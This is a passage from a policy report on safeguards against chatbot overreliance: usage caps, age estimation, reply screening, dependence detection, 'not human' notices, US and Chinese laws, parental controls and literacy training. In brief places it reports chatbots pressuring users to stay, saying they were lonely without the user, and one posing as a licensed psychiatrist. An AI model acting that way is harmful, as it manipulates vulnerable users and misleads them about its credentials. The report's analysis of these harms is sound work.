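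In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang used a survey that did record ages and found a different result. The study examined the stricter rule of August 2021, which banned minors from online games on weekdays and allowed them one hour in the evening on weekends and holidays. Wang compared high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, before and after the change. The rule cut minors' internet use by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%. Both fell even though about a third of minors got round the rule by using their parents' accounts.

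But the minors didn't measurably study more, get better grades or become healthier. A cap on a companion app could also fail to produce measurable benefits. If the app harms users by replacing time with other people, a cap helps only when they spend the freed time with others, and a lonely user may have nobody to spend it with. A company that tests a cap should measure users' social contact, sleep and dependence as well as their hours.

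China's rules also had advantages over a single company's cap, because players had to register with official identity documents and the rules applied to the whole industry.

### Lockouts, memory and personas

A lockout may cause some of the distress it is meant to prevent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable.

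In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts from before and after 30 changes that companies made to companions on 19 platforms. The changes included shutdowns, removed features and age restrictions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately afterwards. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed features that sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

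These figures probably overstate the harm of a typical change. Apart from cases where users lost their companion entirely, Do and colleagues included only changes with a documented negative reaction. A lock that lifts the next morning is also much milder than a shutdown. Still, the findings are a reason to warn users before a lock. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people beforehand that an immersive AI conversation would end reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. An app could announce a session lock ten minutes ahead, which would also give users time to finish what they were saying.

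Memory limits do not seem worthwhile, since the one in Kirk and colleagues' trial hardly affected attachment. Users can also get round a limit by pasting in a summary of earlier chats. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes as emotional labour the work some users already did to remember things for a companion that kept forgetting. A memory limit could therefore make people put more work into the relationship.

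A company could also restrict the persona, for example by ruling out romantic partners or requiring a neutral manner. But a neutral manner isn't necessarily safer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the expressive voice. Among people who talked for longer, the neutral voice was also associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised result, because it depends partly on how long people chose to talk. But it fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that the coldest chatbot left the most people feeling worse after saying goodbye. Banning particular behaviour, such as claiming to be lonely without the user, seems safer than making the whole persona cold.

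### Estimating users' ages

To apply strict limits only to minors, a company has to know which users are minors. Software can estimate this from what people write about and when they are online. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the software will misjudge some people, and the harm from these errors depends on how many minors use the app.

Suppose the software recognises 90% of minors and mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The table shows the results for two apps with a million users each.

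| | 5% of users are minors | 20% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors restricted | 45,000 | 180,000 |
| Minors missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 47,500 | 40,000 |
| Share of restricted users who are adults | 51% | 18% |

The accuracy figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect estimate. The same software may be acceptable in an app popular with teenagers but very annoying in one used mainly by adults.

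Companies usually let adults who were wrongly blocked as minors prove their age with an identity document, which corrects the error only for those willing to provide one. Someone who has told a companion about an affair or a suicide attempt may prefer losing the companion to attaching a passport to those conversations. A company should still count these people as wrongly blocked, even though they could have appealed.

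A teenager using a parent's account can pass a single identity check, as many did in China, but software that keeps estimating the user's age may detect the teenager from cues such as mentions of homework. It may also restrict the parent who shares the account.

### Screening the chatbot's replies

Another approach is to check each reply before the user sees it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports a small test of this. "Parasocial" originally described one-sided attachments to performers and characters, and here it describes similar attachments to chatbots.

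The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations. In ten, a parasocial relationship developed; in another ten, the chatbot was only sycophantic; and the last ten had neither problem. A second copy of Claude read each conversation as it unfolded and judged five times at every step whether the relationship was parasocial. The table shows how many conversations the system would have blocked under three rules.

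| Judgements needed to block | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Any one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Under the strictest standard of proof, Claude made no errors and identified the parasocial conversations within the first few messages. But the test included so few conversations that the true error rates could still be up to about 26% for missing parasocial conversations and about 14% for wrongly blocking others. Claude also both wrote and judged the conversations, and it may have made the parasocial ones unusually obvious, whereas real attachment often develops over weeks, among messages about everyday things like work and dinner.

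The system used about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chatbot. A company could reduce the cost by using a smaller model as the judge or by screening only some conversations.

The action the software takes when a reply fails the check matters as much as the check's accuracy. Ending the conversation would be a harsh response to a sycophantic reply. If the software instead rewrote the reply to remove flattery or neediness, a false alarm would do the user very little harm and might even help. The researchers suggest rewriting but didn't test it.

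### Detecting dependence in what users write

Software can also look for dependence in users' messages. Nguyen and colleagues defined 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot or letting it settle emotional questions, and had people label every message in their donated Character.AI and Replika conversations. They then used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, to look for the same behaviours.

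For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions performed satisfactorily, which mainly meant an F1 score of at least 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.

The two failures were in detecting users who said they had no need to talk to other people and users who returned compulsively. No detector caught any example of either, though both are close to the core of what makes emotional reliance excessive. The first appeared only five times in the data and the second only once, so there was little to test. Compulsive return is also hard to see in a message, and a company could find it much more easily in its records of when people open the app.

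The successes are also somewhat overstated. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of many combinations using the same conversations they reported results for, and some behaviours came from only two or three conversations. They also excluded 41 conversations that were purely role-play. A companion app can't exclude role-play, so it would have to work out whether "I can't live without you" comes from the user or from a character the user is playing.

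### How many false alarms?

Suppose a company with a perfect detector interrupts every user whose conversation shows any of the 14 behaviours. Suppose also that its users resemble those who donated conversations, and that an interruption is justified only if the conversation also contains visible harm.

Of the 114 conversations, 72 (63%) contained at least one of the behaviours and 12 (11%) contained visible harm. If the company interrupted all 72, at least 60 of the interruptions (83%) would be false alarms, because at most 12 of those conversations contained visible harm.

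The third assumption is the most debatable. Some of the 60 users may have suffered harm that didn't show in the chat, and others may have been heading for harm, so an early interruption could be useful. But some of the visible harm was frustration with a bad reply, which an interruption might have made worse.

A narrower trigger would interrupt only conversations containing claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs. Only five conversations contained such claims, so this would bother few people, but it would miss at least seven of the 12 conversations with visible harm.

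A real detector also makes mistakes. The share of its flags that are right is

share of flags that are right = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of messages that show the behaviour, h is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of other messages that it flags by mistake.

One example is detecting emotional dependence, meaning messages that seek comfort or support from the chatbot itself. The best detector's published scores are consistent with it catching about 78% of these messages and being right in about 78% of its flags. But Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a mixture in which one message in five showed the behaviour, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other messages. In the full set of conversations, only 1.4% of users' messages showed the behaviour. At these rates, the detector would correctly flag about 109 of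 every 10,000 messages and wrongly flag about 532, so only 17% of its flags would be right.

This is probably too pessimistic, because half of the other test messages were deliberately difficult ones that showed a different overreliance behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying their test scores to ordinary use. But a rarer behaviour certainly means more false flags for each correct one.

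The errors also add up for each user. At a false-flag rate of 5.4%, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 67% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Requiring three flags before intervening cuts the chance of a mistaken intervention to about 9%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a detector that wrongly flags someone's way of writing will probably keep flagging it.

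Waiting for a pattern before intervening also fits how the behaviours were distributed. Five conversations accounted for 61% of all the messages that showed any of them. But the most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. The widower who chats most evenings and still sees his daughter would presumably show it too, so it shouldn't trigger an intervention by itself.

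### What to do when the software raises a flag

Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a drastic one. A chatbot that keeps settling someone's emotional questions could start by asking what they think. Break reminders that the user can dismiss are similarly mild. Locking the account or alerting someone else would need far more evidence than a few automated flags, and a human should review the case first.

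Even mild responses can upset users or make them feel unheard. When a chatbot encouraged one participant to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Another told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name, which he took as proof that it wasn't listening. An automatic message sent at the wrong moment could do the same.

A company can also route sensitive conversations to a stricter model that is better trained to handle distress and dependence. The conversation continues, and the user doesn't have to do anything. But the benefit depends on how many sensitive messages the detector catches. If it catches 78% of them, and the stricter model gives half as many harmful replies, routing prevents 39% of the harmful replies to sensitive messages. Using the stricter model for everyone would prevent 50% and need no detector,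 so routing is worthwhile mainly when the stricter model is too slow, expensive or dull to use all the time.

Routing can also change a companion's personality in the middle of a painful conversation. The stricter model should keep the companion's name, its knowledge of the conversation and as much of its manner as is safe. It should stay in place until the conversation ends. If the software chooses a model separately for each message, the personality may change from one reply to the next, and the user will soon learn which words bring the old one back.

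### How users can get round each safeguard

All of these safeguards fail if the user switches to another company's companion. They differ in how easily users can bypass them without switching and in how much reason they give users to switch.

| Safeguard | How to evade it in the same app | Reason to leave | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit or overnight lock | Open a second account | Strong | Engineering |
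| No memory of earlier chats | Paste in a summary | Moderate | Weak engineering |
| Restricted persona | Ask for the old one through role-play | Strong for attached users | Engineering, if the restriction holds |
| Limits based on estimated age | Write like an adult | Strong | Engineering |
| Screening and rewriting replies | Hard, as the user may not notice it | Weak | Engineering |
| Routing to a stricter model | Reword the message or start a new chat | Moderate | Engineering |
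| Detection followed by advice | Ignore the advice | Weak | Administrative |

These are judgements about design, since none of the studies measured evasion in companion apps. Screening seems preferable because users have little reason to evade a safeguard that neither takes away their companion nor limits their time with it. A hard limit works more dependably on users who stay, but it may drive away the people it was meant for.

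### The cost to privacy

To detect dependence, software has to read people's most intimate conversations, and the better methods need weeks of them. These conversations also contain secrets about partners, relatives and friends who never agreed to the monitoring.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep the results as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. The company has an obvious incentive to do so, because the users who find it hardest to leave are also the most likely to pay to stay. Screening the chatbot's replies is less invasive, since the software can check a reply and discard the result without building a record of the user. A daily limit is even less invasive, because the software only has to track how long the user has been chatting that day.

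A company that tracks dependence can limit the damage. It can run the detector on its own machines, as Nguyen and colleagues did, instead of sending conversations to an outside firm. It can store a count of recent flags without the messages behind them, delete the count after a month, and keep it from advertising and subscription staff. Users should also be able to see when the software has flagged them and dispute the flag, since they can't correct a mistake the company never reveals.

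## Disclosures, reminders and other rules

Notices have become the most common safeguard in US chatbot laws, even though the hierarchy of controls ranks them near the bottom. They cost almost nothing to add and can be the same for everyone, whereas software that detects dependence has to read people's conversations.

### How a notice is supposed to work

A notice protects people only if they see it, understand it, believe it and act on it. The share it protects is

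share protected = s × u × b × a

where s is the share of users who see the notice, u is the share of those who understand it, b is the share of those who believe it, and a is the share of those who then act. Suppose 80% see a warning, 90% of them understand it, 90% of those believe it and 25% of those act. The warning protects 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 16%. Making it impossible to miss would raise that only to 20%, while doubling the share who act would raise it to 32%. The numbers are invented, but a law that prescribes how conspicuous a notice must be helps mainly with the first step.

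Any of the steps can fail. Regular users stop noticing a warning that is always in the same place. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is easy to understand, but the father with the syrup can't learn from it how often the chatbot is wrong about doses. He may believe the warning in general but not apply it to the answer in front of him, because the earlier answers were fine. Even if he doubts the answer, he still has to get up and find the bottle to check it.

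Reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human has limited value because most of them already know it, and the reminder doesn't include any advice on what to do.

### Telling people what they already know

*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research by the institute Data & Society, which interviewed chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. The users generally knew they weren't talking to a human but still found comfort in the conversations, often when they were alone and upset. Oduro concludes that there are more effective ways to reduce isolation or harm than telling users what a chatbot is.

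Trials of companion-like chatbots support the same conclusion. The adults in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial presumably knew they were talking to an AI, but the relationship-seeking versions still left them sadder when conversations ended.

Some users like chatbots partly because they aren't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, warn in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users a chatbot isn't human might do harm. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Higley (2026) interviewed Campos-Castillo about their reasons.

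- Many people think that a chatbot, unlike a human, won't judge or tease them. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment.
- Some users are already sad that their companion is artificial, and a reminder could make them sadder.
- Someone with nobody else to rely on may feel more isolated. Campos-Castillo fears that this could increase suicidal thoughts in some users.

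These warnings come from reasoning rather than from a trial of reminders. The first two effects could also partly offset each other in an average. If reminders make some users confide more and drive others away in distress, total use might hardly change even though both groups end up worse off. A good trial would randomly assign companion users to different reminders or to none, and report results for the most isolated users separately.

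Labels can matter when people don't know who wrote something. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when told a reply came from an AI. This is good evidence that labels can affect feelings, but weak evidence for repeating the label every three hours to someone who downloaded an app called an AI companion and presumably already knows it's an AI.

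Researchers also disagree about timing. Oduro recommends notices about the chatbot's limitations and the signs of dependence during emotionally heavy exchanges. Campos-Castillo worries that a badly timed reminder will make distress worse. Both could be right, because "you have turned to this chatbot every night this week" gives the user new information, while "this is not a human" may upset them without telling them anything new.

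### Warnings about wrong answers

A general disclaimer appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' trial had mixed results.

Many users are already suspicious of chatbots in general but lack a way to know which answers to doubt. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a Common Sense Media survey in which about half of teenagers said they distrusted information from chatbots. Those aged 13 and 14 were more trusting than older teenagers.

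Laws can also address one source of overtrust directly, by forbidding chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot called "Emilie" that had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A chatbot that never claims the credential protects users without any effort from them, whereas a disclaimer would leave the false claim on the screen and rely on users to discount it. Neither a ban nor a disclaimer would have helped the father much, because his chatbot only had to sound confident for him to trust it.

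### Break reminders

A break reminder at least suggests an action, but its effect depends heavily on when it appears. Suppose the student who talks to her companion for three and a half hours an evening has a 30% chance of stopping at each reminder.

| Reminder | Average time per evening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| After three hours | 3.35 hours | 4% |
| After two hours | 3.05 hours | 13% |
| Every hour | 2.36 hours | 33% |

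The last row is probably too optimistic, since someone who has dismissed two reminders is likely to dismiss a third. Even if she always obeyed it, a three-hour reminder could save her only the last half hour, or 14%. Like a daily cap, it would also miss people who use the app often but briefly.

Gambling companies have used similar messages for years. Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) pooled 18 studies of them in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*. Pop-ups improved behaviour by about half a standard deviation (0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.75) and beliefs about gambling by slightly less (0.41). These effects are moderate, which is better than one might expect from a control so low in the hierarchy, but they are short-term and varied a lot between studies.

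Results from a real online casino are less encouraging. In *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 games in a row. Before the casino introduced it, 5 of the roughly 4,200 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there. Afterwards, 45 of a similar number did. The message made stopping nine times as common, but players carried on in about 99% of sessions.

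A message after 1,000 games reaches only the most persistent players, who are probably the hardest to stop. A reminder after three hours of chat has the same problem. Gambling messages may also have an advantage over chat reminders, because they can show players how much money they have lost, and a long conversation has no similar total to show.

### The main laws, clause by clause

New York was the first state to pass a law specifically about chatbots. Its notice rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companion apps to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions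 and requirements* (2025) also requires companies to try to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users who express them to a crisis service.

California followed with SB 243, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). For adults, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026.

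China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not to task-oriented tools such as those for customer service and education. Xinhua describes their main requirements.

The table places the clauses by who must still act after the company has complied.

| Law | Clause | Who must act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours | The user | Administrative |
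| New York | Crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | The user, who must make contact | Administrative |
| California SB 243 | "Not human" notice if people would be misled | The user | Administrative |
| California SB 243 | Protocol to stop the chatbot producing suicide or self-harm content | Nobody | Engineering or substitution |
| California SB 243 | Crisis referral | The user | Administrative |
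| California SB 243 | AI disclosure, and a break and "not human" reminder every three hours, for known minors | The minor | Administrative |
| California SB 243 | Reasonable measures against sexual content for known minors | Nobody | Engineering or substitution |
| California SB 243 | Statement that companions may not suit some minors | The minor or a parent | Administrative |
| EU AI Act | Informing people that they are dealing with an AI | The user | Administrative |
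| China | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | The user | Administrative |
| China | Pop-up on signs of dependence | The user | Administrative |
| China | Intervention in extreme distress | Depends on the intervention | Administrative if it only advises |
| China | No encouragement of addictive use | Nobody | Substitution |

The European duty and California's rule for adults address deception. A notice is well suited to that, because someone who thinks they are chatting with a human learns that they are not. New York's repeated notices go to people who already know this, so they make sense only as a safeguard against dependence, and the evidence that they work for that purpose is poor.

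China's pop-ups, which appear when a user shows signs of dependence, are better targeted than reminders on a timer, but they still depend on the user's response. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar quoted by Xinhua, suggests telling users who confuse virtual and real relationships that "This is a machine, not a real person". That might help someone who is confused, but most of the people in Data & Society's research weren't.

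The crisis clauses have more room to improve on current practice. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers' health crises with 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants gave specific referrals in 73% of cases, but companion chatbots did so in only 11%. A legal duty could therefore mean that many more people see a helpline number, although they would still have to contact the helpline themselves.

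SB 243 has some gaps. Its clauses on minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. It also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a five-minute pause might restart the three-hour clock for reminders. From July 2027 companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number could rise because of more distress, better detection or more users, so it will be of little use in judging whether the referrals work.

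### How US states have followed

According to JCOTS, states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and governors signed 16, but at most 12 of those 16 laws date from 2026. The figure of 16 comes from a list in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which includes at least four laws from 2025, among them SB 243 and New York's companion law. New York appears twice on the list, so the 16 laws come from 15 states.

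Fourteen of the 16 require some notice that the chatbot isn't human, and 12 of those also require reminders at fixed intervals.

| Notice required | Laws | States |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for everyone every three hours | 7 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island, Washington |
| A notice that covers adults, but timed reminders only for minors | 5 | California, Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
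| A notice but no timed reminders | 2 | Maine, Utah |
| Neither | 2 | New Hampshire, New York (2026 budget law) |

Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. The two Virginia bills that JCOTS reviewed would have required pop-ups every 30 minutes for all users. The student, who talks to her companion on 200 evenings a year, would have seen about six an evening, or 1,200 a year. It seems unlikely that she would still be reading them by the spring.

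A New Hampshire law can make a provider liable if its chatbot knowingly encourages a child towards harm such as drug use or self-harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). The law doesn't prescribe a safeguard at any level of the hierarchy, so the provider has to find one that works.

Many of the laws combine notices with stronger clauses. But Oduro notes that, apart from requiring suicide protocols, companion laws typically restrict a chatbot's design only for minors. JCOTS notes that harms to adults have been documented too. It also argues that laws shouldn't treat companions differently from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the technology and design they share. In a survey JCOTS cites, 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT and only 9% used Character.AI, so a law covering only products sold as companions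 would miss most of the chatbots teenagers use.

A weak federal rule could also displace stronger state ones. The proposed SAFE BOTs Act would require chatbots to give minors a break reminder after three hours and block states from passing laws on the same matters.

### The case for notices

Notices are cheap, reach everyone and leave people free to carry on. A widower who enjoys his evening chats can dismiss a reminder in a second, whereas a lock would end his conversation. A reminder can therefore be worthwhile even if its effect is very small. If an app has 100,000 long sessions a night and a reminder ends 1% of them, 1,000 people stop earlier at almost no cost to the company.

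This argument works better for break reminders than for "not human" ones. A break reminder that fails is a minor nuisance, but a "not human" reminder that fails may hurt the loneliest users if Campos-Castillo is right. Until somebody runs a trial, it would be sensible to state clearly, once, that the chatbot isn't human, and to use later reminders to suggest a break. JCOTS recommends something similar for all users, with a permanent label that the chatbot isn't human and a break reminder every two hours.

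Notice requirements are also easy to enforce, because an outsider can check for a reminder much more easily than for excessive flattery. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If the company knew the student was a minor and skipped her reminder on 200 evenings, a court that counted each evening as a separate violation could award her $200,000, provided she could show that the violations had injured her.

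Rules on design may also be harder to defend in US courts. JCOTS reports a debate about whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' output or users' right to receive it. Either protection could limit such rules.

The main danger is that companies will use notices instead of more effective safeguards. A company can fully comply with a reminder rule while its chatbot keeps pressuring users to stay, so compliance doesn't show that users are safer.

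### California moves up the hierarchy

Less than a year after approving SB 243, California passed a much stronger law for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), and OpenAI supported it.

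From 1 July 2027, companies that allow minors to use a companion chatbot must apply default settings that only a parent can change. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults:

- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day across the company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

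These are engineering controls because they protect teenagers without requiring them to do anything. They would cut the student's three and a half hours to two hours if she were under 18 and didn't switch to another company's app. The one-hour limit looks weaker because the clause sets no minimum gap between sessions.

The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or claiming to be human or capable of emotion. The last of these addresses a flaw in reminders, since a notice that a companion isn't human does little good if the companion then says it was lonely all day.

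Adam's Law also fixes SB 243's weakness on age. Companies must either determine users' ages, normally from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under the second option, adults avoid an age check but face the two-hour limit unless the company actually knows they aren't children.

Adam's Law could restrict general assistants, because it uses SB 243's definition of a companion, which depends on what a chatbot is capable of. A 17-year-old might then reach the daily limit while revising for an exam. The law also deletes SB 243's clauses on known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, minors would lose the old protections six months before the new defaults begin.

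By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The tests won't show that the features reduce dependence, but they will expose controls that nobody can find, so the requirement deserves copying elsewhere.

### Parental controls

Most parental controls require much more from parents than these defaults do. JCOTS describes several that companies offer voluntarily. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's, turn off Meta's AI characters or disable Snapchat's chatbot. Google lets children under 13 use Gemini only through its Family Link service, where a parent can turn access on or off. Despite these measures, Common Sense Media rates all these companies' chatbots as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk".

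A parent with two children who each use five apps has ten sets of controls to find, learn and revisit whenever a company changes them. Suppose only 30% of parents ever use these controls. If the controls are off by default, they can protect at most 30% of children. If they are on by default and half of those parents loosen them, 85% of children remain protected. Parents have the same power to change the controls in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the default.

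Alerts require a parent to act at a particular moment. Under the text of Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line. It may choose the crisis line even if a parent's account is linked. It is required to notify a parent, if practicable, only when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. This is less strict than Lecher's report that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

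An alert helps only if the parent sees it, is nearby and responds well. Some parents are the reason a child is in distress, so the law rules out the alert where it would put the child at risk of serious harm. A direct link to a crisis line avoids that problem, but the child has to use it.

### Rules at work

The Californian laws largely leave rules for workplace chatbots to employers. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, and Adam's Law exempts employers that provide a chatbot exclusively to their staff.

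An employer might tell staff to check every figure that a chatbot gives them. This rule is harder to enforce than the Norwegian factory's rule on safety glasses, because a supervisor can see who isn't wearing glasses but can't tell by looking whether a report has been checked. The rule would work better if it required staff to leave a record of their checks, such as a source beside each figure. A manager could then check a sample. If 10% of the figures in a long report had no proper source, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20).

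Employers can also set rules by task. JCOTS states that it used generative AI for taking notes in some interviews and for background research, but not for outlining, writing or editing its report. Staff can follow a rule like that more easily than an instruction to use AI responsibly, because they know which tasks are allowed. The permitted tasks still carry some risk, since a wrong fact from background research can end up in a report that people wrote themselves.

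These rules work only if managers support them. If a deadline leaves no time for checking and nobody looks at the sources, staff will soon learn that the rule is optional. An employer that wants people to check a chatbot's work has to treat checking as part of the job, even if it takes up some of the time the chatbot was meant to save.

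## Training users and relying on them to protect themselves

Employers can give their staff time to check a chatbot's work, but people at home have to decide for themselves which answers to check and when to stop chatting. This vigilance resembles personal protective equipment (PPE) because each person must use it correctly, with every answer, for as long as they use chatbots. A father who checks a chatbot's answer about a dose of syrup against the label has to check again the next time he asks.

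The comparison with personal protective equipment (PPE) isn't exact. Teaching users to check answers is formally an administrative control, and only the checking itself is like PPE. Checking also works only if the user knows where to look, whereas a mask protects wearers who know nothing about the vapour. And checking is a skill, so unlike a mask it can improve with use or fade without it. Practice could also weaken the habit of checking. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, a careful user finds nothing wrong in 95 of every 100 checks and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

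### How many errors checking catches

The formula for earmuffs that come off for part of the day also works for checking:

remaining share of errors = (1 − c) + c × (1 − k)

where c is the share of wrong answers that users check, and k is the share of errors that a check catches. If users check 30% of answers and each check catches 80% of errors, the remaining share is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so 76% of errors get through. Perfect checks would still leave 70%. Checking twice as many answers with the same skill would leave 52%, so a lesson should first try to make people check more often.

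The example assumes that users pick answers to check at random. If they choose well, and the 30% of answers they check include 60% of the wrong ones, 52% of errors remain. But if the wrong answers are unusually convincing and users check only 15% of them, 88% remain.

Users' own doubt is a poor guide to which chatbot answers need checking. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 US adults to solve 20 law school admission problems with ChatGPT's help. On a 100-point scale, participants' average confidence was 82 when their answer was right and 77 when it was wrong.

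An average can also hide large differences between people. For *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some checked everything the chatbot told them, and others never checked. If 30% of users check everything and the rest check nothing, 76% of errors get through overall, but the people who never check catch none of theirs. A voluntary course in checking would probably attract the people who need it least.

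People in experiments do somewhat better than the 76% figure, but they also reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was wrong in a quarter of the decisions. Participants overrode between 35% and 44% of the wrong advice, depending on the interface, which left 56% to 65% of the errors. About two-thirds of all the overrides rejected advice that was right.

### What gets people to check

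A check is worth making if it costs less than the errors it prevents. With the earlier figures of a 5% error rate and £200 per wrong dose, a check that catches 80% of errors saves £8 on average. If the father values his time at £15 an hour, reading the label for half a minute costs him about 13p, but spending 45 minutes on a long leaflet costs £11.25.

People should therefore check more when checking is easy and the stakes are high. Making checks easy doesn't seem to be enough, though. In *The Decision to Verify*, a button next to the chatbot opened a web search for the question, but many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the particular answer. The chatbot also gave links with its answers, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened.

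People who consulted a second AI tended to answer more accurately, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers chose questions on which web sources were confusing, so search may work better for everyday questions. A second chatbot can also repeat the first one's mistake. Participants stood to gain only 10p per question, so the experiment can't show how carefully people check when more is at stake, such as when parents check a child's medicine.

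For serious questions, a fixed rule seems better than relying on users to doubt the chatbot. With the rule "Read the bottle before giving any dose," the father knows exactly what to do, and the rule works even when he trusts the chatbot completely.

### Trials of AI literacy training

AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Two recent school studies had quite different results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), Estonian students read a short text before solving maths puzzles. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils attended a workshop where they practised judging and improving a chatbot's answers.

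| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36, aged 18–19 | 116, mostly aged 13–15 |
| Training | A text that took about four minutes | A two-hour workshop |
| Random assignment | Yes | No, by class timetable |
| Time until the test | None | Two days |
| Bad suggestions accepted, trained and untrained | 49% and 56% of wrong answers | 52% and 67% of poor prompts |
| Good suggestions rejected, trained and untrained | 37% and 19% of right answers | 26% and 21% of good prompts |

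The text seems to have made students warier without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more right answers, and that increase was statistically significant, but the drop in wrong answers they accepted could be due to chance. If students responded the same way to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, for every 1,000 answers they would accept about 7 fewer wrong ones and reject about 160 more right ones. But with only 36 students, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

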